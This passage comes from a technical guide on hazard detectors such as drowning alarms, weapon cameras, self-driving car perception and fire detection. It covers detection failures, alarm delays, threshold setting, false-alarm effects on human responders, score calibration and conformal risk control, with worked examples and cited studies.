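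The district has since put Omnilert on more cameras and bought weapon scanners from another company, Evolv. The scanners can detect hidden guns, but they also miss some. Evolv had earlier settled a US government lawsuit over its claims, including the claim that its system could detect all weapons.

Omnilert points out that the same cafeteria camera later raised an alert when police officers drew their guns. This shows that the camera, the model and the alarm worked for a gun in plain view, but not how often an attacker's gun would come into view early enough, which depends on the attack. The district told Musa that the software would have been triggered in the 2023 shooting at Nashville's Covenant School, where the attacker came from outside and carried weapons openly. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union counters that many attackers hide their weapons until shortly before using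 them. To estimate the success rate of this link, a school needs separate figures for attackers who carry their weapons openly and those who hide them.

### Hazards the model sees but does not recognise

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, from about 110 metres away. The *Vehicle Automation Report* by the NTSB, the US accident investigation board, records how the software's classification of her changed.

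| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
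| 1.5 | Unknown | Standing still, partly in the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It gave an "other" object no goal and treated it as stationary. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. Because the woman's classification kept changing, the software repeatedly predicted that she would stay still or travel along the adjacent lane, although she was walking steadily across the road.

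The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it might not have predicted her path right away, because it assigned pedestrians a goal only when they were near a crosswalk. Fortune (2019) quotes the NTSB as finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The board's final report is more precise. It explains that the software could use a person's speed and direction to predict that they would cross away from a crosswalk, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

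This case would have passed a test that checked only whether the sensors could detect an object ahead, so a useful test has to check whether the whole system would respond to the danger.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. According to Fortune, the company told the board that the new version would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber designed the new version with this crash in mind, so that result is weak evidence that the software would detect hazards it had not yet encountered.

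### Hazards nobody asked the model to report

Most detectors can report only the types of hazard their designers chose. A drowning detector has no alert for a chlorine leak. General-purpose AI models that accept pictures and written instructions can describe almost anything, but if their instructions concern something else, they may leave out a danger they could have reported.

Shin (2026) measured this effect in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*. The term "inattentional gap" comes from inattentional blindness in people. In a well-known experiment, about half of the people counting basketball passes failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit.

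Shin wrote 64 descriptions of medical scans from templates. Each contained a lung nodule and a second finding that could kill the patient, such as air trapped under pressure around a lung. When the instruction was to report all significant findings, four models mentioned the dangerous one almost every time. When it was to provide a detailed work-up of the nodule, the results were much worse:

| Model | Share of dangerous findings reported |
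|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% |

The inattentional gap is the reporting rate under the open instruction minus the rate under the narrow one, which was 0.92 for GPT-4o. Shin counted only descriptions for which the model had reported the danger under the open instruction, so the gap excludes dangers that the model could not recognise at all.

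In another part of the experiment, the models were told to report only the nodule, and none ever mentioned the danger. It is fair to say they were following instructions there. That explanation is less reassuring for the detailed work-up, because a doctor might well request one and the request doesn't forbid other findings. GPT-4o completed the work-up in 88% of cases and omitted the danger in 80%, so a test of the requested task alone would have given it a good score.

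Pictures produced a similar effect. Shin added a yellow star or a faint disc to chest images and asked the models to count the ribs. GPT-4o never mentioned the star while counting, although it nearly always did when asked to describe everything. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned it 54% of the time. In 36 written driving scenes, where the hazards were more obvious, the gap was smaller.

Answer length also seems to matter. In another test, asking a single narrow question cut reports of the danger from 100% to almost none and produced the shortest answers. An instruction to answer only "yes" or "no" about one hazard leaves no room to mention any other.

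More capable models did not reliably do better. Under the narrow instructions, GPT-5 reported none of the dangers, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported at most 9%, and Claude Opus 4.8 reported between 83% and 96%. The GPT-5 result for the work-up is based on only nine usable pairs of answers because many of its responses were empty.

Shin gave a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the original descriptions and the narrow reports by GPT-4o mini, and told it to flag any critical finding that the reports had left out. It found the missing danger in all 24 cases, but it also raised three false alerts on 24 descriptions that contained no second danger. That rate may be acceptable for a scan that a doctor will read anyway. At the same rate, a model that checked one picture a minute for ten hours a day would raise 75 false alerts a day, compared with five for the example pool.

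The size of the gap in a real detector is still uncertain, because Shin used constructed descriptions, added artificial objects to the images, and had language models judge the answers. Newer models have also replaced those in the study. But an owner can make the same comparison with any detector that takes written instructions, by running it on the same pictures with its usual instruction and with an open one. The usual instruction suppresses any hazard that the detector reports only under the open one.

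### Filters that wait too long

Many detectors wait for a hazard to persist before they raise an alarm, so that a splash or a brief reflection doesn't set them off. The wait can become much longer than its designers intended. Suppose a drowning detector checks the picture once a second and needs ten positive checks in a row. If p is the chance that a check is positive and k is the number needed, the average wait in seconds is:

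average wait = (1 − pᵏ) ÷ ((1 − p) × pᵏ)

If the model recognises the swimmer in 90% of checks, the average wait is 19 seconds. At 70%, it is nearly two minutes, because each failed check restarts the count. These averages assume that checks fail independently. In practice, failures tend to cluster, for example while glare covers the swimmer, so some alarms will come promptly and others very late. A rule that accepts any eight positive checks out of ten is less affected by missed checks but lets more false alarms through.

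Gas detection systems often use a different filter, called voting, in which at least two detectors must detect gas before the plant shuts down. With two detectors that each have an independent 90% chance of detecting a leak, both will detect it 81% of the time. With three, the chance that at least two will detect it is 97%. But a small leak may reach only one detector, and then the system will not shut the plant down, even if every detector works perfectly.

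Uber programmed its test car to wait one second before braking when the software detected an emergency. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the human operator took over. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently.

The software applied the one-second delay in emergencies, when the car had the least time to spare. It defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or changing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. Within those limits, a car travelling at 45 miles an hour needs about 42 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 2.1 seconds at that speed. If stopping was the only way to avoid a collision, any hazard that the software recognised less than 2.1 seconds before the car would reach it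 triggered the delay.

In Tempe, the software recognised that a collision was imminent about 1.2 seconds before impact, according to Rappler. The one-second delay left about 0.2 seconds to respond. Even without the delay, the car could not have stopped in time within its braking limits, so the slow recognition did more harm than the delay. Braking at once would have reduced the impact speed, but the design allowed full braking after the delay only if that could prevent the collision completely. Otherwise, the car would sound a warning and slow gradually. The Volvo's own emergency braking system, which might have provided a separate layer of protection, was inactive during the test.

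### Warnings that bring no help, or bring it too late

An alarm can leave the detector and still fail to bring help. A watch may lose its connection, or a message may reach a phone that nobody is carrying. Cancellations can also be missed, as in the false alarm over a bag of crisps near Baltimore.

A warning can also reach the right person and be ignored. In September 2025, a man at a sports centre in Linkou, near Taipei, lost his balance, fell backwards into the pool and soon stopped moving. A lifeguard ignored other swimmers' warnings and left the poolside. Two more lifeguards realised what was happening only after swimmers had pulled the man to the edge and shouted for help, according to SETN's *旁人狂揮手！林口運動中心泳客失足溺斃 3救生員竟視若無睹* (2026) ("Bystanders waved frantically as swimmer drowned"). He died, and a court convicted all three lifeguards of causing death by negligence. Lifeguards may find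 it even easier to ignore a buzz from a watch that has been wrong five times that day than warnings from people who can see the swimmer.

The Uber car's main safeguard in an emergency was its human operator, who was looking down towards her phone, according to the accident board's findings in Bus & Motorcoach News. The software was designed not to sound a warning of the collision until the one-second delay was over, too late for even an alert driver to react.

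Each link therefore needs a time as well as a success rate. Suppose someone must reach a swimmer at the example pool within 60 seconds of the swimmer going still. The filter takes 10 seconds and the message takes 5. The lifeguard needs 10 seconds to look and decide, then 25 to reach the swimmer. The total is 50 seconds, which leaves 10 to spare. These times are also illustrative.

If the model recognises the swimmer in only 90% of its checks, the average wait at the filter rises to 19 seconds and the spare time falls to one second. At 70%, help arrives on average more than a minute and a half too late. The alarm log would still show an alert and a prompt response, so the delay would go unnoticed unless someone also recorded when the swimmer went still.

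## Setting the alarm threshold

The threshold is usually the easiest part of a detector to change, since changing it requires no new camera or model. Decision theory has a simple rule for choosing it, which weighs the harm of a false alarm against the harm of a miss. At a pool, this rule produces so many false alarms that lifeguards may stop responding to them, so the owner has to account for how lifeguards react when setting the threshold.

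### The textbook rule

Let p be the probability that a hazard is present, given what the camera shows. If the detector stays silent, the expected cost is p × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of a miss. If it sounds, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of a false alarm. Sounding is cheaper when:

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the detector should sound when a hazard is more likely than not. If a miss is nine times as bad, it should sound when the probability of a hazard exceeds 10%. Suppose, for illustration, that a false alarm costs $10 in a lifeguard's time and attention and a missed drowning costs $10 million. The detector should then sound whenever the probability of a drowning exceeds about one in a million. If the lifeguard would notice 70% of the drowning swimmers that the detector missed, the average cost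 of a miss falls to $3 million, which raises the threshold to only about one in 300,000.

The base rate shows how weak that evidence is. The example pool has 1,000 harmless dives, breath-holds and floats a day, or 730,000 for each real incident. So before anyone looks at the picture, a given event has about a one in 730,000 chance of being a drowning, which is above the rule's threshold of one in a million. The detector should therefore sound for every event that doesn't look safer than average.

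The same rule can be written in terms of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often drownings produce a given score than harmless events do. The detector should sound when:

likelihood ratio > harmless events per hazard × C_false ÷ C_miss

For the example pool, the right-hand side is 730,000 × 10 ÷ 10,000,000, or 0.73. With the detector's d′ of about 3.4, setting the threshold at this ratio would reduce misses from 20% to about 4% but raise more than 50 false alarms a day. If drownings were ten times rarer, the required ratio would be 7.3, and at the best setting the detector would miss about 13% of drownings and raise 11 false alarms a day. A threshold that suits one pool may therefore be wrong for another, even if the detector and the costs are the same.

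### How many false alarms for each true one

The detector in the example pool misses one incident in five, so its 3,650 false alarms for each real incident amount to about 4,560 for each true alarm. That ratio would be about 13,700 to one if glare tripled the false alarms to 15 a day, and about 40,000 to one at the textbook setting. At a wave pool with an incident every week, five false alarms a day would mean only 44 for each true one.

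At the example pool, a true alert sounds once every two and a half years on average, so a lifeguard who works there for one summer will probably never hear one.

The textbook rule counts every false alarm as a $10 loss, however many came before it. If people respond more slowly or less often as false alarms accumulate, each false alarm also makes the next true alarm less useful, and the rule doesn't account for this.

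### How false alarms change the response

Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, after a 1984 book by the psychologist Breznitz. Joachim Meyer's later distinction between compliance and reliance suggested that false alarms would reduce only compliance, and misses only reliance.

*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes an early test that partly supported this, a 2006 experiment by Dixon and Wickens. Participants flew ten simulated missions while watching gauges for faults. There were ten real faults, and the researchers made the warning system produce either five false alarms or five misses. False alarms mainly harmed the gauge-watching, while misses mainly harmed the other tasks.

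*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) reports a stronger test with a less clear-cut result. In it, 32 students steered a cursor with a joystick while checking whether a hard-to-read gauge had left its safe range, which it did in half of the 80 trials. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were right 60% of the time. The errors were all false alarms for one of these last two groups and all misses for the other, and the students knew which kind to expect.

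| Aid | Students' d′ | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 seconds |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.42 seconds |
| 60% right, misses only | 2.61 | 0.88 seconds |
| 60% right, false alarms only | 2.04 | 1.91 seconds |

The aid that gave false alarms left students slower and less accurate than having no aid. They still agreed with 93% of its true alarms, so they seldom ignored a real fault, but they seem to have checked the gauge first. The aid that missed faults did not make students slower or less accurate to a statistically clear degree.

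False alarms also reduced reliance. The false-alarm aid never missed a fault, so students could safely have ignored the gauge while the aid was silent. But they steered worse during silent periods than students with the perfect aid, which suggests that they kept checking the gauge. Such checking is wasted effort in a control room, but it could be useful at a pool, because a lifeguard who distrusts the detector may keep scanning the water.

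People ignore fewer alarms when they can check them. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments on a simulated chemical plant, in which between 10% and 90% of alarms were true. When participants couldn't check the alarms, and half or fewer were true, most participants left many unanswered. According to Schuler's summary, this happened much less when participants could check, but it happened again when their workload was heavier. A lifeguard can usually check an alert with a glance. The share of unanswered alerts, r, may therefore stay low on a quiet morning and rise on a crowded afternoon, when more people are at risk.

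At least one experiment favours a lower threshold, despite the extra false alarms. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots used a warning system for approaching aircraft that was right about 75% of the time. The system made as many misses as false alarms for the first 12 pilots and, with a lower threshold, four false alarms per miss for another 12. The second group detected conflicts much better, with a d′ of 3.38 against 1.89, and also steered better, though some of their responses were about a second slower. The researchers could not fully explain why the improvement was so large. They also warned against extending the result to rare hazards, because about 70% of the alarms in the experiment were true.

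### Whether a poor aid is worse than none

The often-repeated rule that an aid must be right at least 70% of the time to be worth having comes from a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon, which combined 35 results from 20 studies. As Schuler reports, they compared people's performance with and without diagnostic aids and fitted a line through the results. Aids improved performance when their reliability was above about 70% and worsened it when their reliability was lower. Reliability explained 41% of the variation, so other factors accounted for much of the difference between studies. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) still cites a threshold of 70–75%.

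A later product-sorting experiment by Wiczorek and Meyer is consistent with this. Students working alone had a sensitivity (d′) of 1.79, which fell to about 1.6 with an aid that was right 70% of the time. They followed some of the aid's advice, although they would have done better to ignore it. Even an aid that was right 90% of the time clearly improved performance only when students learned after each decision whether they had been correct.

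However, in *Operators' Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey tested alarms with reliabilities from 68.75% to 93.75% in a flight simulation. Participants benefited even from the least reliable alarms, although they had to work harder to divide their attention and did relatively worse on another task. The reliability an alarm needs to be useful probably depends on how well people do without it and how easily they can check it.

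A bigger problem for pools is that "reliability" here means the share of all the aid's decisions that are correct, including decisions to stay silent. Faults were common in most of these experiments, but real emergencies at a pool are rare. The example pool's detector is correctly silent for 995 of every 1,000 harmless events, so its reliability is about 99.5%, even though fewer than one in 4,000 of its alarms is true. A detector that never sounded would have an even higher reliability. A pool's owner therefore can't use the 70% rule to judge whether a detector is good enough.

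### The 2026 driver-warning experiments

*Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) summarises the usual finding that people depend more on automation as it becomes more reliable, though the increase is smaller than it should be. Schuler's analysis of 22 studies found the same for alarms. When the share of alarms that were true rose by ten percentage points, the share that people acted on without checking rose by about seven.

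Song and Wolfe (2026) did not see this pattern in an experiment reported in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*. They showed drivers short dashcam clips and asked them to spot hazards that called for an immediate response. In the first experiment, with 46 drivers, every clip contained a hazard. Three beeps sounded near the hazard's onset in 80% of clips, and the rest had no beeps. The beeps helped at every timing tested, and those that came half a second early sped up responses by about 400 milliseconds.

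The second experiment, with 48 drivers, added clips without hazards, so some beeps were false alarms. The beeps were right in 80% of clips for one group and 50% for the other. Neither group detected hazards faster or more accurately with beeps than without them, and a statistical test favoured the conclusion that the beeps had no effect. Under the 70% rule, the beeps should have helped the first group and hindered the second.

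Song and Wolfe suggest that the number of false alarms may matter as well as their share. Their drivers heard at least 20 false alarms in a session, while several earlier simulator studies that found warnings useful had eight or fewer. But Song and Wolfe's drivers already got about 93% of answers right, which left little room for improvement. They were also fully attentive, and distracted drivers might have gained more from the same beeps.

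False alarms also seem to do more damage when they come first. Weibull, Norell and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, tested 80 drivers in a simulator that warned them of ambulances and police cars approaching from behind. Each driver received two true alerts and one false one. At the first true alert, drivers delayed the emergency vehicle by an average of 1.6 seconds if they had not yet had the false alert, and 8.5 seconds if they had. By the last alert, the two groups no longer differed significantly.

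That recovery may not happen at a pool, where a lifeguard might hear thousands of false alarms without a true one. The result still supports running a new detector silently for its first weeks and adjusting it before lifeguards receive any alerts. The experiments show that false alarms can change behaviour, but they don't provide a formula for predicting r from the number of false alarms, so the owner has to measure r on site.

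### Correcting the rule for people's behaviour

Instead of using the textbook rule, the owner can choose the threshold that minimizes the total miss rate from the break-even sum, d × h′ + (1 − d) × r. Lowering the threshold reduces d, the detector's miss rate, but the extra false alarms may raise r. Suppose the lifeguard at the example pool has relaxed somewhat and misses 30% of the drownings that the detector misses, so h′ is 0.30. The figures for r in this table are also invented.

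| False alarms a day | d | r | Total miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 11.7% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 7.6% |
| 16 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 16.5% |
| 30 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 25.3% |

The detector misses half as many drownings in the third row as in the second, yet more than twice as many go unnoticed. Both the first and third rows are worse than the lifeguard working alone, who misses 10%. In the first row, this is because the lifeguard has relaxed and the detector misses too many drownings to make up for it.

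If d is 0.10, the lower threshold is better than the present one only if r stays below about 5%. More careful scanning would not be enough to fix the result in the third row either, because unanswered alerts alone would account for 13.5% of drownings even if the lifeguard noticed every swimmer the detector missed.

The calculation still uses a pessimistic assumption about unanswered alerts. If the lifeguard would notice 70% of the swimmers in those alerts anyway, the totals are 6.5% for the second row and 7.1% for the third. The lower threshold then does little harm but still brings no benefit. A supplier who offers a more sensitive setting should therefore expect questions about how response rates changed at pools that adopted it.

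### What it costs to cut false alarms

Standards for pool detectors limit false alarms as well as misses, and plant engineers limit how many alarms one operator receives. Designers can meet such limits in several ways other than raising the threshold, but each either causes more misses or delays the alarm.

Suppose a detector waits to see whether a hazard signal persists before it sounds the alarm, and each extra five seconds of waiting halves the false alarms. At the example pool, the steps between alarm and rescue take 40 of the 60 seconds available, so the detector can wait at most 20 seconds.

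| Wait | False alarms a day | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 10 | 15 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 5 | 10 seconds |
| 15 seconds | 2.5 | 5 seconds |
| 20 seconds | 1.25 | None |

Each additional five seconds of waiting removes fewer false alarms than the previous five. The times in the table assume that the model recognises the swimmer at every check. If it does so in only 90% of checks, a nominal 15-second wait lasts 39 seconds on average, and help arrives 19 seconds too late.

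Engineers also use a dead-band, where an alarm starts at one level and clears only at a lower one. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* (Herdt, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the methods for stopping "chattering" alarms, which switch on and off as a reading fluctuates. A drowning detector could sound at a score of 0.8 and reset only below 0.6. This prevents repeated alarms for one floating swimmer without delaying the first alarm. But a second swimmer who gets into trouble before the reset might not trigger a new alarm, so the detector needs to track each swimmer separately.

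Requiring both the camera and a wristband to detect a drowning before an alarm sounds might almost eliminate false alarms, but it could also miss more drownings. If the wristbands detect 90% of drownings and the two sensors fail independently, both sensors detect only 72% of drownings, so d rises from 0.20 to 0.28. With h′ at 0.30, the total miss rate would be 8.4% even if lifeguards answered every alert, up from 7.6% now.

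Combining the two sensors' scores before applying a threshold works better than requiring two separate alarms, because a very strong signal from one sensor can make up for a weak one from the other. In signal detection theory, the combined d′ of two independent sensors is the square root of the sum of their squared d′ values. Adding a second sensor with a d′ of only 2 would raise the example detector's d′ from 3.4 to about 3.9 and, at five false alarms a day, cut its miss rate from 20% to between 8% and 9%. The gain is smaller if the same conditions cause errors in both sensors.

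**Zones and schedules.** An owner can switch the detector off in the places or at the times it causes the most trouble. Older bathers exercising at the pool's edge are an obvious source of false alarms, so an installer might mask the edges, but that would create blind spots like the one reported in Taipei. If one drowning in ten happens in the masked area, d again rises to 0.28, and no improvement in lifeguards' responses can bring the total below 8.4%. A longer wait or a higher threshold in that area would miss fewer drownings than masking it.

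A detector can also be more sensitive at scheduled times. Industrial plants use state-based alarms, which have different limits for different modes of operation, and a pool could do the same. After closing time, anyone in the water is a reason for an alarm. During an aqua-aerobics class, the detector might wait longer before sounding an alarm, provided the setting changes back when the class ends. Herdt and colleagues note that letting staff adjust the limits sometimes increases missed events.

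**Human verification.** A reviewer can check each alert before it reaches the lifeguard. Suppose the reviewer takes five seconds, rejects 90% of false alarms and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones. At the present threshold, this slightly raises the total miss rate, because d rises to 0.24 and r, already low, has little room to fall. Even if r fell to 0.01, the total miss rate would be 8.0%.

Verification is more useful at a lower threshold. With d at 0.10, the reviewer would forward fewer than two of the 16 daily false alarms. If r then stayed at 0.02, the total would fall to 6.1%. The gain disappears if the reviewer wrongly rejects more than 11% of true alerts. The review also takes five of the ten spare seconds.

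Reviewers face the cry-wolf problem too, since nearly every alert they see is false. Song and Wolfe cite research on medical imaging and baggage screening in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. A reviewer who serves 100 pools like the one in the example would see a real drowning about once a week, among some 11,000 false alarms. The owner should therefore ask the supplier to demonstrate the 5% figure with real alerts mixed into an ordinary shift, as rarely as they normally occur.

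## Calibrating the detector's confidence and recognising when it cannot see

The textbook rule for setting a threshold requires the probability that a hazard is present, but a detector only produces a score. A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of a drowning only if the detector is well calibrated, so that about 80% of the events it scores 0.8 are real. An owner can measure calibration with labelled clips and often improve it by adjusting one or two numbers. Calibration doesn't help a swimmer the model never detected, so the owner also needs a limit on misses and a way to tell when the camera's view has failed.

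### Measuring and correcting the scores

Suppose a supplier runs a drowning detector on 1,000 clips held out from training. Some show staged drownings and others show harmless behaviour that looks similar. The supplier groups the clips by the detector's score and counts the drownings in each group.

| Average score | Clips | Drownings | Share that are drownings | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
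| 0.10 | 400 | 76 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 0.30 | 200 | 76 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 100 | 62 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| 0.90 | 200 | 162 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

A reliability diagram plots the share of drownings against the average score. If calibration were perfect, every point would lie on the diagonal. Here the points lie above it at low scores and below it at high ones, so the scores are too extreme at both ends. The error at the low end is more dangerous, because drownings are nearly twice as common among the lowest-scoring clips as their average score implies.

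Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between score and share, weighted by the number of clips in each group:

ECE = 0.4 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.078

Temperature scaling corrects scores that are too extreme. It converts each score s to log-odds, ln(s ÷ (1 − s)), divides them by a temperature T, and converts the result back to a score. The supplier picks the T that best fits a set of labelled clips. With T at 1.58, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.80, because its log-odds fall from 2.20 to 1.39. The corrected scores are all within 0.01 of the observed shares, and the ECE falls to 0.009. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another, so it can also correct scores that are all too high or all too low.

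Neither method changes how the clips rank by score, so neither makes the detector better at telling drowning from play. If the supplier adjusts the threshold to match the new scores, the hits, misses and false alarms stay the same. Calibration helps whoever sets the threshold interpret the scores, and helps the lifeguard too if the display shows confidence.

A correction is also valid only for the mix of events in the clips. The earlier illustrative test had ten harmless events for each drowning, and a detector calibrated on it would have an average confidence of 94% when it sounded at the middle threshold. At the example pool, the ratio of harmless events to drownings is 73,000 times as high as in the test, and fewer than one alarm in 4,000 is true. Platt scaling can allow for this by subtracting 11.2, the natural logarithm of 73,000, from the log-odds, but the confidence would then be close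 to zero for almost every alarm, including most of the true ones.

### Averages that hide the dangerous cases

Suppose that 40 of the 400 lowest-scoring clips show swimmers in glare, and that 30 of those 40 swimmers are drowning. After temperature scaling, all 400 clips score about 0.20, close to the overall share of swimmers in the group who are drowning, 0.19. But that share is 0.75 in glare and 0.13 elsewhere. The ECE of 0.009 does not reflect this difference. Even if the supplier put the glare clips in a separate group, they would add only 0.022 to the ECE, because they make up 4% of all clips.

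The owner should therefore ask for a separate reliability table for each condition that matters. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) describes a method that groups detections by their position and size in the picture as well as by score. At a pool, this grouping could show that the scores are right for adults near the camera but badly wrong for small children at the far end.

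Object detectors, which draw a box around each thing they find and give the box a score, can also have a misleadingly low ECE because they propose many boxes with scores near zero. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) identifies this as a drawback of using ECE for them. If 900 such boxes have the right score and another 100 boxes have scores 0.20 too high, the ECE is only 0.02.

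### Swimmers without a score

Calibration corrects the confidence scores of the boxes that the detector drew. A person the detector missed has no box, and so no score to correct, and a supplier who checks only the boxes will never find out about that person. *TRIM* (2026), a study of how to monitor detectors that use laser scans, gives this as the reason confidence alone can't reveal missed objects.

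How many misses leave no trace depends on the detector. *SparseVoxelDet* (2026) sorted the 15,215 misses of a system that looks for drones by cause:

| Cause of the miss | Share |
|---|---|
| Found, but scored below the threshold | 67.6% |
| Found, but the box fitted too poorly to count | 21.7% |
| Box removed as a duplicate of an overlapping one | 8.7% |
| No box at all | 2.0% |

A lower threshold could recover most of these misses, but not the boxes removed as duplicates. A pool's owner should ask about duplicate removal in particular, because two overlapping boxes may mark a parent and a child sinking beside them.

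Combining several detectors can turn some complete misses into low scores. The microscopy study averages an object's scores across all the detectors, counting a miss as zero. If one detector out of five finds a swimmer with a score of 0.9, the swimmer's combined score is 0.18, and an alarm threshold below that would still flag the swimmer.

Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025), in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, built a detector that estimates the probability that an area is empty. Their model learns how densely objects are likely to occur at each point in the picture. Adding up the density over an area gives Λ, the expected number of objects there, and the probability that the area is empty is e^(−Λ). For a stretch of water with a Λ of 0.05, that is about 95%. They report that these probabilities were well calibrated and that the model found objects about as well as standard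 detectors.

The probabilities reflect sources of uncertainty found in the training pictures, such as small or half-hidden objects. The model does not by itself account for scenes unlike any it was trained on, so it could still rate water under an unfamiliar kind of glare as almost certainly empty.

If a pool's detector loses track of a swimmer in the middle of the pool, the swimmer is still there, so the software can also treat the loss as a possible emergency instead of closing the track. This will cause false alarms when swimmers cross paths, and it can't help anyone the detector never found.

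### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control sets the threshold from observed misses, so a hazard without a score counts in full. It limits the expected miss rate and works even if the scores are badly calibrated. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) applies it first to a detector's threshold and then to its boxes and labels. For a hazard alarm, the threshold is the part that matters:

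1. Choose α, the highest acceptable expected miss rate.
2. Collect n hazards that played no part in training. For each, record the highest score that the detector gave it in time to act, or zero if the detector didn't find it.
3. Start with a high threshold and lower it until (n ÷ (n + 1)) × observed miss rate + 1 ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α.
4. Stop there, because the highest threshold that meets the condition gives the fewest false alarms. Then count the false alarms on a separate set of harmless events.

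If the detector misses m of the n hazards, the condition simplifies to (m + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α. In effect, this counts the next hazard as a miss. Suppose there are 199 hazards and the threshold equals the tenth-lowest score, so nine hazards fall below it. If the next hazard is of the same kind as the others, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 200th. The chance that it falls below the threshold is at most 10 in 200, or 5%.

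| Hazards collected | Misses allowed, α = 0.10 | Misses allowed, α = 0.05 | Misses allowed, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1 | 0 | Not possible |
| 99 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| 199 | 19 | 9 | 1 |
| 999 | 99 | 49 | 9 |

Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 1% therefore requires at least 99 hazards with none missed. With fewer hazards, only a detector set to sound the alarm every time can guarantee that limit.

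The guarantee is an average over all the sets of hazards an owner might have collected, but each owner has only one set, which may happen to contain easy cases. With 199 hazards and nine misses, there is about a 46% chance that the detector's true miss rate is above 5%, though it will usually be between 2% and 8%. An owner who wants to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5% could allow only four misses, and an acceptance test needs this stricter calculation.

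The guarantee also assumes that future hazards resemble the collected ones. Recording 199 real incidents at the example pool would take almost 400 years, so the collected hazards would have to come from other pools or from staged drownings. Healthy lifeguards acting in good light may be easier to detect than an exhausted child. Ten clips of one staged drowning also don't count as ten hazards, because the detector will probably find all of them or none.

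Missing labels cause a less obvious error, because the detector can overlook an unlabelled person in a calibration picture without adding to the miss count. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) compared the original labels of four widely used image collections with corrected ones. The corrected labels left out 50% to 72% fewer objects.

### A test on fire and smoke

In *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, Sandireddy (2026) applied the method to two small public detectors, YOLOv8n and YOLOv5s, using 4,306 test images. Each image was given the score of its highest-scoring box. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, YOLOv8n missed 17.3% of the images that contained fire or smoke, and YOLOv5s missed 8.4%. A buyer who swapped one detector for the other and kept the same threshold would have roughly doubled or halved the misses without knowing it.

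Sandireddy then split the images in half 200 times, set the threshold on one half and measured the results on the other.

| Limit on misses | YOLOv8n: missed | YOLOv8n: false alarms | YOLOv5s: missed | YOLOv5s: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.8% | 1.3% | 9.9% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 9.2% | 0.9% | 6.9% |

The method kept average misses within every limit, with quite different thresholds for the two detectors, typically 0.277 and 0.420 at the 5% limit. At the 1% limit, YOLOv8n's false alarms would rise from about 14 a day to 55, assuming one image a minute for ten hours. Ordinary footage might produce fewer, since many of the images without fire show scenes that people could mistake for it.

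Sandireddy tried to remove noise by ignoring boxes that covered less than 0.1% of the image, but this raised false alarms at the strict 1% limit even further, to 19.1% and 21.9%. Some of the hardest images contained only a distant fire or a thin plume, so the threshold had to drop almost to zero to catch them by other means.

The detectors were also weaker at early warning. At the 5% limit, they found only about 92% and 91% of the images with smoke but no flames, which the average did not show because they did better on the other images. Smoke is often the first sign of a fire, so an owner might need a separate limit for it, with its own set of smoke images.

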